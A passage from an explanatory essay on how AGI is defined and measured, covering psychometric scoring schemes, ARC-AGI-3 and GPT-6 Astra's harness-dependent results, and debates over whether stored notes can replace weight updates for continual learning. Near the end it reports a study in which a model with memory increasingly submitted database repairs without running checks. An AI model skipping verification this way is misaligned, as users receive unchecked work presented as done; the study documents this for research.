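Hendrycks and colleagues' method gives the assistant 90% if its notes count as an external tool, but might give it about 95% if they don't, since the notes could earn about half of the storage points. Very few of the storage tests measure improvement with practice, so the assistant could come within about five points of AGI while hardly learning from its experience. *Continual Learning* draws the same distinction between storing experiences and learning from them.

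DeepMind's method places the same assistant at the 70th percentile for memory and the 10th for learning. The learning score is a serious weakness, and strong mathematics can't make up for it because the method doesn't combine the scores into a total. The assistant treats prices as cents because those instructions are in its notes, but after a year it is no quicker to recognize that some other number might be in the wrong unit.

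The separation seems right for judging continual learning, but it is still mostly theoretical. Burnell and colleagues showed profiles only for hypothetical systems. They also listed learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition as areas where existing tests have large gaps.

### Equal weights

Nothing in CHC theory implies that storage should be worth exactly as much as speed. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects more specifically to averaging, which lets a system make up for having no memory by being good at something else. He proposes a family of averages for the ten domain scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀:

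*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. At *p* = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of all ten scores, which is zero if any score is zero. Fourati averages the results for *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (the total in an earlier version of the paper) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

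The direction is sensible, but the exact numbers mean little. Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth so that the formula still works. If that constant were a thousand times smaller, GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% would halve, since the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5 Pro's 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common scale.

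His measure shows how much the overall score depends on the choice of average. In his simulation, raising GPT-5's storage score from 0% to 30%, with its other scores unchanged, increases the ordinary average by three percentage points and the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%.

Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They say that equal weighting is one option among many, which they chose to favour breadth, and that the total score could mislead. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total, which brings them close to DeepMind's position.

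### Human tests and machine minds

A test that measures one ability in people may measure a different one in a machine. Raven's puzzles are meant to test reasoning, and most people see the shapes without effort. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models score 15 to 40 points higher when they get the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images, which puts them ahead of most people. For those models, the image version seems to test largely visual perception.

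Tests can also overstate a model's ability. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended cues. Similarly, a model that saw the test questions in training can answer them correctly without having the ability being tested. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions to catch this, and private tasks like DeepMind's are a stronger safeguard.

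A deeper problem is that CHC theory describes how scores vary together among people. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a psychologist can infer a lot from a short test. The same inference is much riskier for a model. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in storage, a combination that would be very unusual in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid the problem by testing many narrow abilities directly, but each of these abilities still stands in for a wider range of tasks.

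Their storage tests also show why a human sample is useful. One test requires the system to recall a list of 10 to 20 words with at least 90% accuracy after 48 hours' worth of experience, and another requires it to reproduce a short mathematical proof. Many well-educated adults would surely fail both without writing anything down. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not simply a graduate, but nobody knows how many people would reach that score without testing them.

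Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and because customers use the whole system. They acknowledge that this makes the same model seem more intelligent inside better software, as a person might with a calculator. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test is a poor measure of its memory. At a minimum, they require that human participants get the same tools. For the assistant with a notes file, that would mean giving people notebooks, and the test would then compare two ways of keeping notes.

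### Scores since GPT-5

In August 2026, the project page kept by Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In its September review of Astra, AGI Society included psychometric testing, the tradition behind both schemes, among the proposed tests of AGI, but noted that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the proposed dimensions. Based on its published results in mathematics, reasoning and computer use, Astra would probably beat GPT-5's score of 57%. Those results can't be used to score its storage, because that requires teaching Astra new names, voices and procedures, giving it two days' worth of other work, and then questioning it in a new session.

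## AGI defined by the ability to learn new things

A third group defines AGI by how well a system learns. On this view, a system that can do a thousand jobs isn't general if it couldn't learn another. The group includes ARC Prize, a non-profit that makes AI tests. ARC Prize has scored GPT-6 Astra on working out unfamiliar games, but nobody has scored it on how well it stores new memories.

The main argument for this definition is that no training set can contain every task. Some tasks don't exist yet when developers train a model, and others exist in only one place, such as handling prices at a company that stores them in cents. Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed start their research programme from a similar premise, that the world is always far bigger than the system learning about it. People learn what they need when they need it, so supporters of this view think generality is the ability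 to acquire skills rather than the set of skills a system already has.

They also argue that a developer can make a system skilled at any known task with enough training data. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced ARC Prize's latest test, gives an example. When ARC Prize tried Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier set of coloured puzzles, the prompt gave each grid as numbers, with no key to the colours. The model's reasoning still treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code. The model had presumably seen many of these puzzles in training, so its score is weak evidence about how it would handle a new kind of puzzle.

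On the other hand, a training set doesn't have to contain every task if most tasks resemble the ones it contains. For example, one company's refund code looks much like another's. It is an empirical question how much of the world's work is too new for a well-trained model to do, and the answer is probably different for tax returns and laboratory biology.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg, one of the originators of the term AGI, later worked with Marcus Hutter on a mathematical definition of intelligence. Their 2007 paper *Universal Intelligence* treats intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula is:

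Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), added up over every environment *μ* in the set *E*

- *π* is the agent, meaning a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- *μ* is an environment, which is anything that answers actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. *E* contains every environment that a computer program could produce, with the total reward in each limited to 1.
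- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts for 1/1,024 and one that takes 13 bits counts for 1/8,192.
- Υ(*π*), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

A high score requires learning, although none of these terms is called that, because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. If one maze rewards turning left and another rewards turning right, no fixed habit does well in both, so the agent has to find out from experience which one it is in. An agent that takes longer to find out will usually collect less reward.

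Nobody can calculate the score because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces an environment. Which program is shortest also depends on the programming language. The formula ignores the cost of computing, so an agent can think for a billion years before each move without lowering its score. Researchers have tried to make the idea practical. AGI Society lists a test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe that measures how well agents adapt across automatically generated environments.

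Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't require a system to change its weights. In their formula, the rule *π* never changes, and all of the agent's learning comes from applying it to a longer and longer history. A frozen model with an unlimited context window would have exactly this form. An agent can score higher by using its whole history, but this is hard for real models because their context windows fill up.

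### Chollet's measure of efficiency

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, proposed a different measure in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. His full formula averages over many tasks and many ways of teaching each one. For a single task, it comes down roughly to:

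efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much the task differs from what the system has practised. Suppose three coding assistants start work on an unfamiliar codebase, and each ends up handling 90% of prices correctly. The figures below are invented, and the units measure relevant information.

| Assistant | Difficulty | Prior knowledge | Experience | Final score | Efficiency |
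|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | 4 | 90% | 12 / 6 = 2 |
| B | 12 | 2 | 46 | 90% | 12 / 48 = 0.25 |
| C | 12 | 46 | 2 | 90% | 12 / 48 = 0.25 |

The assistants have equal scores, but A is eight times as efficient as the others. B needed many corrections, while C needed hardly any because its developer had already trained it on something similar. C would be a sensible choice for a company working on this codebase. A would probably be the better choice for a codebase that no developer had prepared for, and Chollet's measure is meant to capture that kind of advantage.

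Prior knowledge is hard to measure. A large language model has trained on trillions of tokens, and nobody knows how many bits of that data are relevant to a given task. Chollet avoids this problem by building tests that require only what nearly everyone knows, for example that objects persist and can block one another. If extra knowledge doesn't help, evaluators can compare systems on experience alone. The comparison fails if a developer trains its model on thousands of imitation tests, as ARC Prize thinks happened, deliberately or not, with its first two benchmarks.

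### The games of ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can learn, "as efficiently as a human can". Its third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, tests this with 135 small video games. ARC Prize has published 25 of them, uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test commercial models, and keeps the other 55 for its competition.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo button and selecting a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as door keys. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and shows how the game works, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

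For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical successful person took by the number the AI took, and squares the result. If the person took 10 actions, an AI that took 20 scores 25%, and one that took 100 scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels carry more weight. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

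ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't describe an average person's score. ARC Prize tried each game on roughly ten members of the public in San Francisco and kept it if at least two of them finished it. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145, or about 42%, succeeded. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two out of twelve finished another. The human baseline comes only from people who completed the level. In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum critic momom2 compared setting human and AI scores side by side on this basis to "p-hacking", meaning choosing the analysis that gives the desired result. That seems too harsh, because ARC Prize published its method and much of its data.

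### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra with two kinds of harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games:

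| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores with each harness and come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap is 36 points at max effort and 45 at high effort. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so differences of a point or two in the right-hand column are probably noise.

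Some news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not, and acknowledged that TNW's own launch story had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for a single generation.

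OpenAI had already shown that the harness affects scores. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official software discarded Sol's reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning, and summarising old material instead of dropping it, raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to a sixth. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup keeps comparisons fair. It now publishes both kinds of score.

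Astra's weights were the same in both tests, so the gap comes from what the software carried from one move to the next and is not evidence that learning requires new weights. Astra took good notes, inventing a compact shorthand to record where objects were and which moves to make in what order. But at every effort setting, it did far better when it could also keep the reasoning behind the notes.

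It isn't clear which score is fairer to compare with people's scores. Human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, which is a reason to use the score with the adapter. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness, since a general system shouldn't need special software for each new situation. But the adapter wasn't built for these games, and OpenAI uses the same features in its ordinary products.

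### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

Using the adapter at max effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, praised how efficiently Astra learns. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet had said in the spring that any rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI.

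ARC Prize still says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, and it warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI. Its definition of AGI refers to any skill a human can acquire, but the benchmark tests one narrow family of skills. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike the work of taking over a failing restaurant. ARC Prize wants its next tests to cover open-ended invention and systems that improve themselves.

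ARC Prize describes its benchmarks as a measure of whatever gap remains between AI and people. It more or less agrees with a criticism that a sceptic could make, that it sets a new target whenever a model reaches the old one. This is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but it means that no ARC-AGI score will ever show that a system is AGI.

"Efficiently" is also open to question. ARC Prize measures efficiency only by counting actions, but Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they won. The action count also leaves out Astra's training, which Chollet's original measure would include. Outsiders can't check how many similar games that training contained.

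### Patel's argument about learning on the job

A game of ARC-AGI-3 takes a person a few minutes, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more interested in learning over six months. In a June 2025 essay, Patel (2025) argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast. He rated them five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts, but they did not improve, and he continued to pay a person to do the transcripts. A model might pick up his style halfway through an essay, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

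Patel's analogy is a saxophone lesson in which each student gets one attempt. After the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next, who has to play from those instructions alone. Patel thinks no instructions would be good enough, because so much of the skill is hard to put into words.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he presented this as a dilemma. AI companies were paying for large numbers of practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't.

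Patel tells a story about a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel answers that it isn't worth building a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, when a human worker learns these tasks on the job.

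The dilemma is not strict, because teaching a common skill once, in training, can be cheaper than having every customer's copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for tools like browsers. A company can also make money from Excel skills next year while expecting a much better learner three years later. Spending on practice environments is therefore decent evidence that companies don't expect such a learner within months, but poor evidence about whether they expect one by 2030. Some researchers hope instead that specially trained models will automate AI research and solve the learning problem. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's basic ability to learn could do this. But people who couldn't fly designed the first aeroplanes, so inventing an ability doesn't require having it.

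Patel defines AGI as a system that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Learning matters to him because he thinks a system can't reach that level without it.

In June he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar role. In December he wrote that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, and that companies would probably release a partial version in 2026. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to the June essay, gave even odds for the same ability by the end of 2028, because he expected AI programmers to speed up the research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the problem was so fundamental. He thought people mostly learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning does. He thought models were worse than people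 at judging their own results and learned less from each one, but were improving at both.

### A capable beginner

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a similar idea in an interview with Patel in November 2025. He said that a human being isn't an AGI in the usual sense, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He imagined releasing something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows rather little and would learn to be a programmer or a doctor through a period of trial and error on the job. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

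Models are usually trained before they are put to work, but a system defined by its ability to learn would be deployed first and learn its job afterwards. This also changes what a test before release can show, since the developer would be testing the system before it has learned that job.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, may have similar aims. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) describes a transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting in which the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently called continual learning a major unsolved problem and a step towards AGI. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, but an institution involved in DeepSeek's investment told a Chinese newspaper that the contents were credible. Software produced the English version, which doesn't identify the speakers and includes a warning about possible errors in names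 and numbers.

### Learning quickly and keeping what is learned

Supporters of learning-based definitions often conflate the claim that AGI must learn quickly within a task with the claim that what it learns must last. Chollet's measure and ARC-AGI-3 concern speed, while Patel's video editor and Sutskever's trainee doctor need both speed and retention.

Astra's results are strong evidence that it learns quickly, at least in simple games, but almost no evidence about whether it retains what it learns, because its notes and reasoning last only for a single game. ARC Prize could test retention by giving Astra the same games a month later, in new sessions. People would probably need fewer moves than they did the first time, while a frozen model with no stored notes would need about as many as before.

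ARC Prize's definition seems to require more than its test does. Someone who could play the saxophone on Monday but not on Tuesday hasn't acquired the skill in any normal sense. However, a fast enough learner can sometimes manage without lasting memory. If a system can relearn a game in eight minutes, forgetting it overnight matters little. Relearning won't work for surgery, which takes people years to learn, or for a client's habits, if the client has to explain them again every morning.

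Learning within a task becomes harder to separate from lasting learning as sessions get longer. Legg and Hutter's agent has one session that never ends, so in its case the two are the same.

### Large effects without continual learning

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepts that continual learning is unsolved but argues in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that language models stuck at roughly their mid-2025 level would still transform the economy. He thinks businesses would reorganise work around what models can do, instead of giving up when a model doesn't fit a job designed for a person.

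Mowshowitz also thinks Patel underestimates how much more effort people could put into existing tools. A model that picks up Patel's style after a few paragraphs could start each session with good examples. If a coding assistant keeps undoing an optimisation, a programmer can add a comment in the code explaining why it is there. A company could train a model specially for a valuable job, and Mowshowitz points out that companies already invest years in some employees before they become profitable.

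He doesn't distinguish quick learning from lasting learning, though his proposals rely on them to different degrees. A model trained for one job might need neither. A collection of examples can replace lasting memory, but only if the model can learn quickly from its context window. His argument is therefore stronger against requiring lasting learning than against requiring quick learning.

Patel estimated that if progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have gone away. Waiting won't settle his disagreement with Mowshowitz, because progress didn't stop and businesses have since moved on to much better models.

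## Whether long context and stored notes can replace changes to the weights

Legg and Hutter's ideal agent learns by applying a fixed rule to an ever longer history. A model with frozen weights and a good memory is the practical version of that agent, but people disagree about whether it learns in the sense that matters. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 news article in Transformer, says that learning happens when a model's weights change. It compares a chatbot that relies on saved notes to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on his body because he can't form new memories.

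Part of this disagreement is about what "learning" means, which no experiment will settle. The practical question is whether a frozen model with a good memory can become as good at a job over several months as a model whose weights change.

### Four ways to use experience without changing the model

The simplest way for a language model to use past experience without changing its weights is to keep that experience in the context window. Most of the model's layers calculate a key and a value for each token, both lists of numbers, and software stores these in the KV cache. To predict the next token, the model uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and draws on their values. Earlier text therefore changes the result even though the weights stay the same. This is called in-context learning. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) reports that it can work even for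 patterns the model never saw in training.

A context window holds a limited amount of text, so many systems save a record of each task in a separate store and use retrieval-augmented generation to copy the few records closest to each new request into the window. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) shows that if a system reads its whole memory every time, the text grows in proportion to the number of tasks it has done, but if it retrieves a limited amount, the length stays bounded. For example, with notes of 200 tokens each, a thousand tasks would take up 200,000 tokens. The ten closest notes would take up only 2,000, but the search has to find the right ten.

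An agent can also edit its own instruction files. A skill file describes how to do one kind of task, such as adding a new currency to the checkout code, and the agent loads it when that task comes up. In a method called ACE, the agent keeps a "playbook" of lessons and adds or drops individual entries rather than rewriting the whole file, because repeated summaries tend to lose detail.

A Cartridge stores experience as numbers instead of text. The model first writes thousands of questions and answers about a set of documents. Training then adjusts a small block of keys and values until the frozen model, with that block loaded, answers much as it would with the documents in its context window. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a paper from UC Berkeley and other institutions, used 8,192 generated conversations to train each block, which was the size of 2,048 tokens of context.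 In one test, a single block had to cover almost 1,500 Wikipedia articles. The model's weights don't change, but making the block takes the same kind of training that changes weights, so Cartridges are close to the boundary between storing context and changing weights. Unlike notes, Cartridges can't be read or corrected by hand.

### The case that memory is enough

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argues that extremely long contexts could provide a form of continual learning. It estimates how much work a context window could hold if an agent recorded its screen twice a second, at 250 tokens per image. One million tokens would last about half an hour, 10 million about six hours, and 10 billion about eight months of continuous recording, or nearly three years of eight-hour working days. Text takes far fewer tokens. Epoch AI estimates that a person reads and thinks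 roughly 100,000 tokens a day, or about 35 million a year.

Epoch AI also reported that context lengths had been growing 30-fold a year. At that rate, windows would go from 1 million to 10 billion tokens in under three years. Advertised windows don't seem to have kept up. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take 2 million tokens, but the later Gemini 2.5 Pro took 1 million when Epoch AI wrote, and Transformer still described windows of 1 to 2 million in early 2026. Cost is one reason. Google had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window but decided it was too expensive to release. Epoch AI's argument depends on windows continuing to grow, though only at a fraction of the earlier rate.

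*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, argues for an approach that depends less on very large context windows. After each task, the model writes short memories, which stay in the window permanently, and longer documentation, which it can look up. If a model has a window of 1 million tokens, reserves half for the current task, and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each of ten tasks a day, the memories fill the other half in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which could inherit the notes and compress them. If the model writes only 1,000 tokens of memories a day in total, filling that half takes 500 days.

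The post admits that this doesn't work very well yet. To write a useful note, a model has to identify which information came from the current session, because a fresh copy won't have it. Models can also misuse notes. In one example from the post, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, brought up a saved note in unrelated conversations. The post suggests reinforcement learning as a remedy. A model would write notes after a task, fresh copies would use them on a mix of similar and unrelated tasks, and the reward would depend on performance across the whole series, with a penalty for long notes. This proposal is an untested sketch, but it is plausible because developers already train models to do well on long tasks.

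Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that the ability Patel describes doesn't matter for the current course of AI progress. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he says that "all we need to do is keep scaling systems" to get something indistinguishable from human learning. In a summary on Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, a reader interprets this as scaling context, memory and retrieval until the model seems to learn continuously. The claim is hard to test without knowing how much scaling he means and over what period the system should pass for a human learner, since it could do so for a day but not for a year.

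Predictions about continual learning have the same problem. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. One could say he was roughly right if stored memory counts as continual learning, but not if the weights have to change.

### Crowded windows and unwritten skills

Models often can't make good use of all the context they can accept. In Epoch AI's example, Vending-Bench, models running a simulated vending-machine business sometimes went off course and lost large sums well before their windows were full. Users have a similar problem when a model keeps returning to earlier mistakes in a long chat, and they have to start a new one. A window holding eight months of work would contain many mistakes. But these examples come from models of 2025 or earlier, and Epoch AI says that models were getting much better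 at using long contexts.

Searching a store avoids the crowded window, but stores also get worse with age. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes how stale documents come to dominate the search results as poor entries pile up. If the company with prices in cents switches to tenths of a cent, its store will contain both the old rule and the new one until something removes the old one. The MemoryBank system deals with this by letting memories fade along a curve modelled on human forgetting.

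A more serious difficulty is that some skills are hard to put into words, like playing the saxophone in Patel's analogy. Epoch AI replies that a large enough context window could hold recordings instead of written instructions, and the model could study them during idle time, or that something like a Cartridge could store the skill as numbers. This avoids the need to describe the skill in words, but it assumes that someone has recorded the relevant experience and that the model can extract the skill from the recording.

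*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) objects that retrieved notes never change what a model can do without them, so every session starts from the same competence. That is true almost by definition. The paper also makes the stronger claim that, if a model can learn only a limited amount from its context, an agent that relies on retrieval will need more examples to handle new combinations of familiar things. For example, a coding assistant might have notes on cents, discounts and refunds and still get a discounted refund wrong.

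### Byrnes's linear algebra test

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that better notes won't be enough when the concepts are new to the model. In the discussion of his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he proposes a thought experiment. A developer trains a model on data that excludes linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and everything derived from it, then puts linear algebra textbooks in the context window and asks difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

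Byrnes's reason is that the concepts build on one another. Someone who doesn't understand matrix multiplication can't understand eigenvectors, which are defined in terms of it. A model produces each token in one pass through its layers, and within that pass no information can move from later layers back to earlier ones. Byrnes argues that if the concepts aren't in the weights, the model has to rebuild all of them on every pass, and that it doesn't have enough layers to do so. A human student avoids this problem because her brain changes as she studies, so after a few weeks she readily understands sentences that once meant nothing to her.

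One commenter replied that a model can write out a chain of reasoning with far more steps than it has layers, because every token it produces goes back in at the first layer. The model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to its own way of processing text, and build on it later. Byrnes answered that such an explanation is just another textbook page, which the model still has to understand in a single run. The commenter agreed that current models would fail the test, but thought reinforcement learning might teach models to write explanations they could understand quickly.

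The disagreement is about how much a good explanation can reduce the work of understanding a subject. Byrnes assumes that it can't reduce that work enough, but nobody has measured this, and nobody had run his experiment when he described it. He points out that models struggle with unusual private codebases, and that mathematicians say models haven't produced useful new concepts. The second observation predates OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a proposed solution to the fluid-flow problem, although a proof can be new without introducing a new concept.

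Even if Byrnes is right, his argument may apply to only a small share of work. A model that learns that prices are stored in cents needs a new fact but no new concepts, because it already knows what cents and prices are. The commenter thought that even automating AI research might not require learning anything as deep as linear algebra, because the field already has well-developed concepts.

### Comparing memory with weight updates

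*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. The researchers gave an open model with 9 billion parameters 109 tasks in four environments, such as fixing bugs in one code library or repairing queries to one database. The model made 16 scored attempts at each task before it could learn anything from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. They repeated the experiment with five different task orders.

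The memory simply put successful past attempts in the context window, one per task, until they filled the space set aside for them. To change the weights, the researchers trained an adapter with either reinforcement learning or self-distillation. Reinforcement learning made the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely. Self-distillation trained the model to match a copy of itself that was also given a successful attempt or feedback on a failed one.

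| Method | Code library | File apps | Simulated lab | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Self-distillation only | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Memory only | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Memory and reinforcement learning | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

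Memory alone added about 21 percentage points to the average, and reinforcement learning alone added 8. Using both gained only 2 points over memory alone, which is modest given that each average has a standard error of about one point.

But memory also led the model to skip steps. It stopped looking up things it had already seen, which saved time, but it also increasingly submitted database repairs without running a query to check them. Adding reinforcement learning brought back much of the checking. In a task that required splitting an electricity bill and requesting money from roommates, the model with memory that also kept failed attempts checked the result in 6% of runs and succeeded in 10 out of 16. With reinforcement learning added, it checked in 44% and succeeded in all 16.

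These results are good evidence that useful learning on the job doesn't require new weights. They are weaker evidence about learning over a long career, because each environment had only 21 to 44 tasks. The database environment had the most tasks and was the only one where reinforcement learning alone did better than memory alone, by 0.4 points. Weight updates may catch up as experience accumulates, but such a small difference in one environment isn't enough to establish that.

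*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found that a model can lose gains stored in its instructions or notes when it moves to a new subject, a weakness that Mirtaheri and colleagues' design would be unlikely to reveal. The study took an open model with 8 billion parameters through three unrelated subjects, first using software tools, then finance, then biology, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions, raised its finance performance by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. ACE's playbook had a similar problem. A form of self-distillation that changed all the weights was the only method to finish at or above its starting score in all three subjects. Cartridges barely improved the model's performance on new subjects.

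The results of the two experiments are compatible. Mirtaheri and colleagues stored whole attempts from one environment, where old experience stayed relevant, while GEPA and ACE repeatedly edited a single text for each new subject. A system with a separate skill file for each subject might have avoided the loss. This kind of forgetting is therefore a fault in how a system manages its notes and doesn't prove that notes can't hold the knowledge.

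Larger commercial systems with stored memory left most tasks unfinished in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which contains 120 professional tasks with five levels each. The agents keep their notes and skills throughout, but their weights are frozen. In one task, an agent lists the bug fixes that affect a company's chip, and later has to reuse that list to patch the design and write warnings for customers. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. An agent that fails a level can't try the later ones, which count as failures, so the 47.7% may understate its ability. Completion rates also don't separate what an agent learned from what it could already do. Measuring the difference would require running the same agent with its memory wiped after every level.

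### Results that would settle the dispute

A much longer version of Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment could settle most of the practical question. It would use a leading model and several thousand tasks from one workplace, enough that the full record would not fit in the context window. Some of the tasks should depend on skills that are hard to describe, such as recognising a macrophage on one laboratory's slides. One copy of the model would keep notes and another would update its weights, with the same experience and computing budget. Stored notes would be sufficient for that kind of work if the copy using them kept improving for as long as the other and reached the same level, but not if it levelled off much earlier.

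Testing Byrnes's argument would take a separate experiment with two copies of a model that was never trained on linear algebra. One copy would have linear algebra textbooks in its context window and could write unlimited notes, while the developer would train the other copy's weights on the same books. If the copy with notes solved about as many new problems as the trained copy, Byrnes would be wrong. If only the trained copy succeeded, he would be right about concepts this far from a model's training. If both failed, the experiment would show only that a few textbooks weren't enough for either method.

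## Changing the weights without losing earlier abilities

Comparing stored notes with weight updates fairly requires a model that can keep training for months without getting worse at everything else. Several methods partly achieve this in small models, but some experiments test whether a model keeps its old knowledge, some whether it learns new facts, and some whether it learns new skills. For example, that a company stores its prices in cents is a fact, while checking the units of any unfamiliar number is closer to a skill.

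### Why new training damages old abilities

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the error would change if the weight changed slightly. The algorithm calculates the gradient only from the current training data, so training on pricing code alone doesn't account for database queries.

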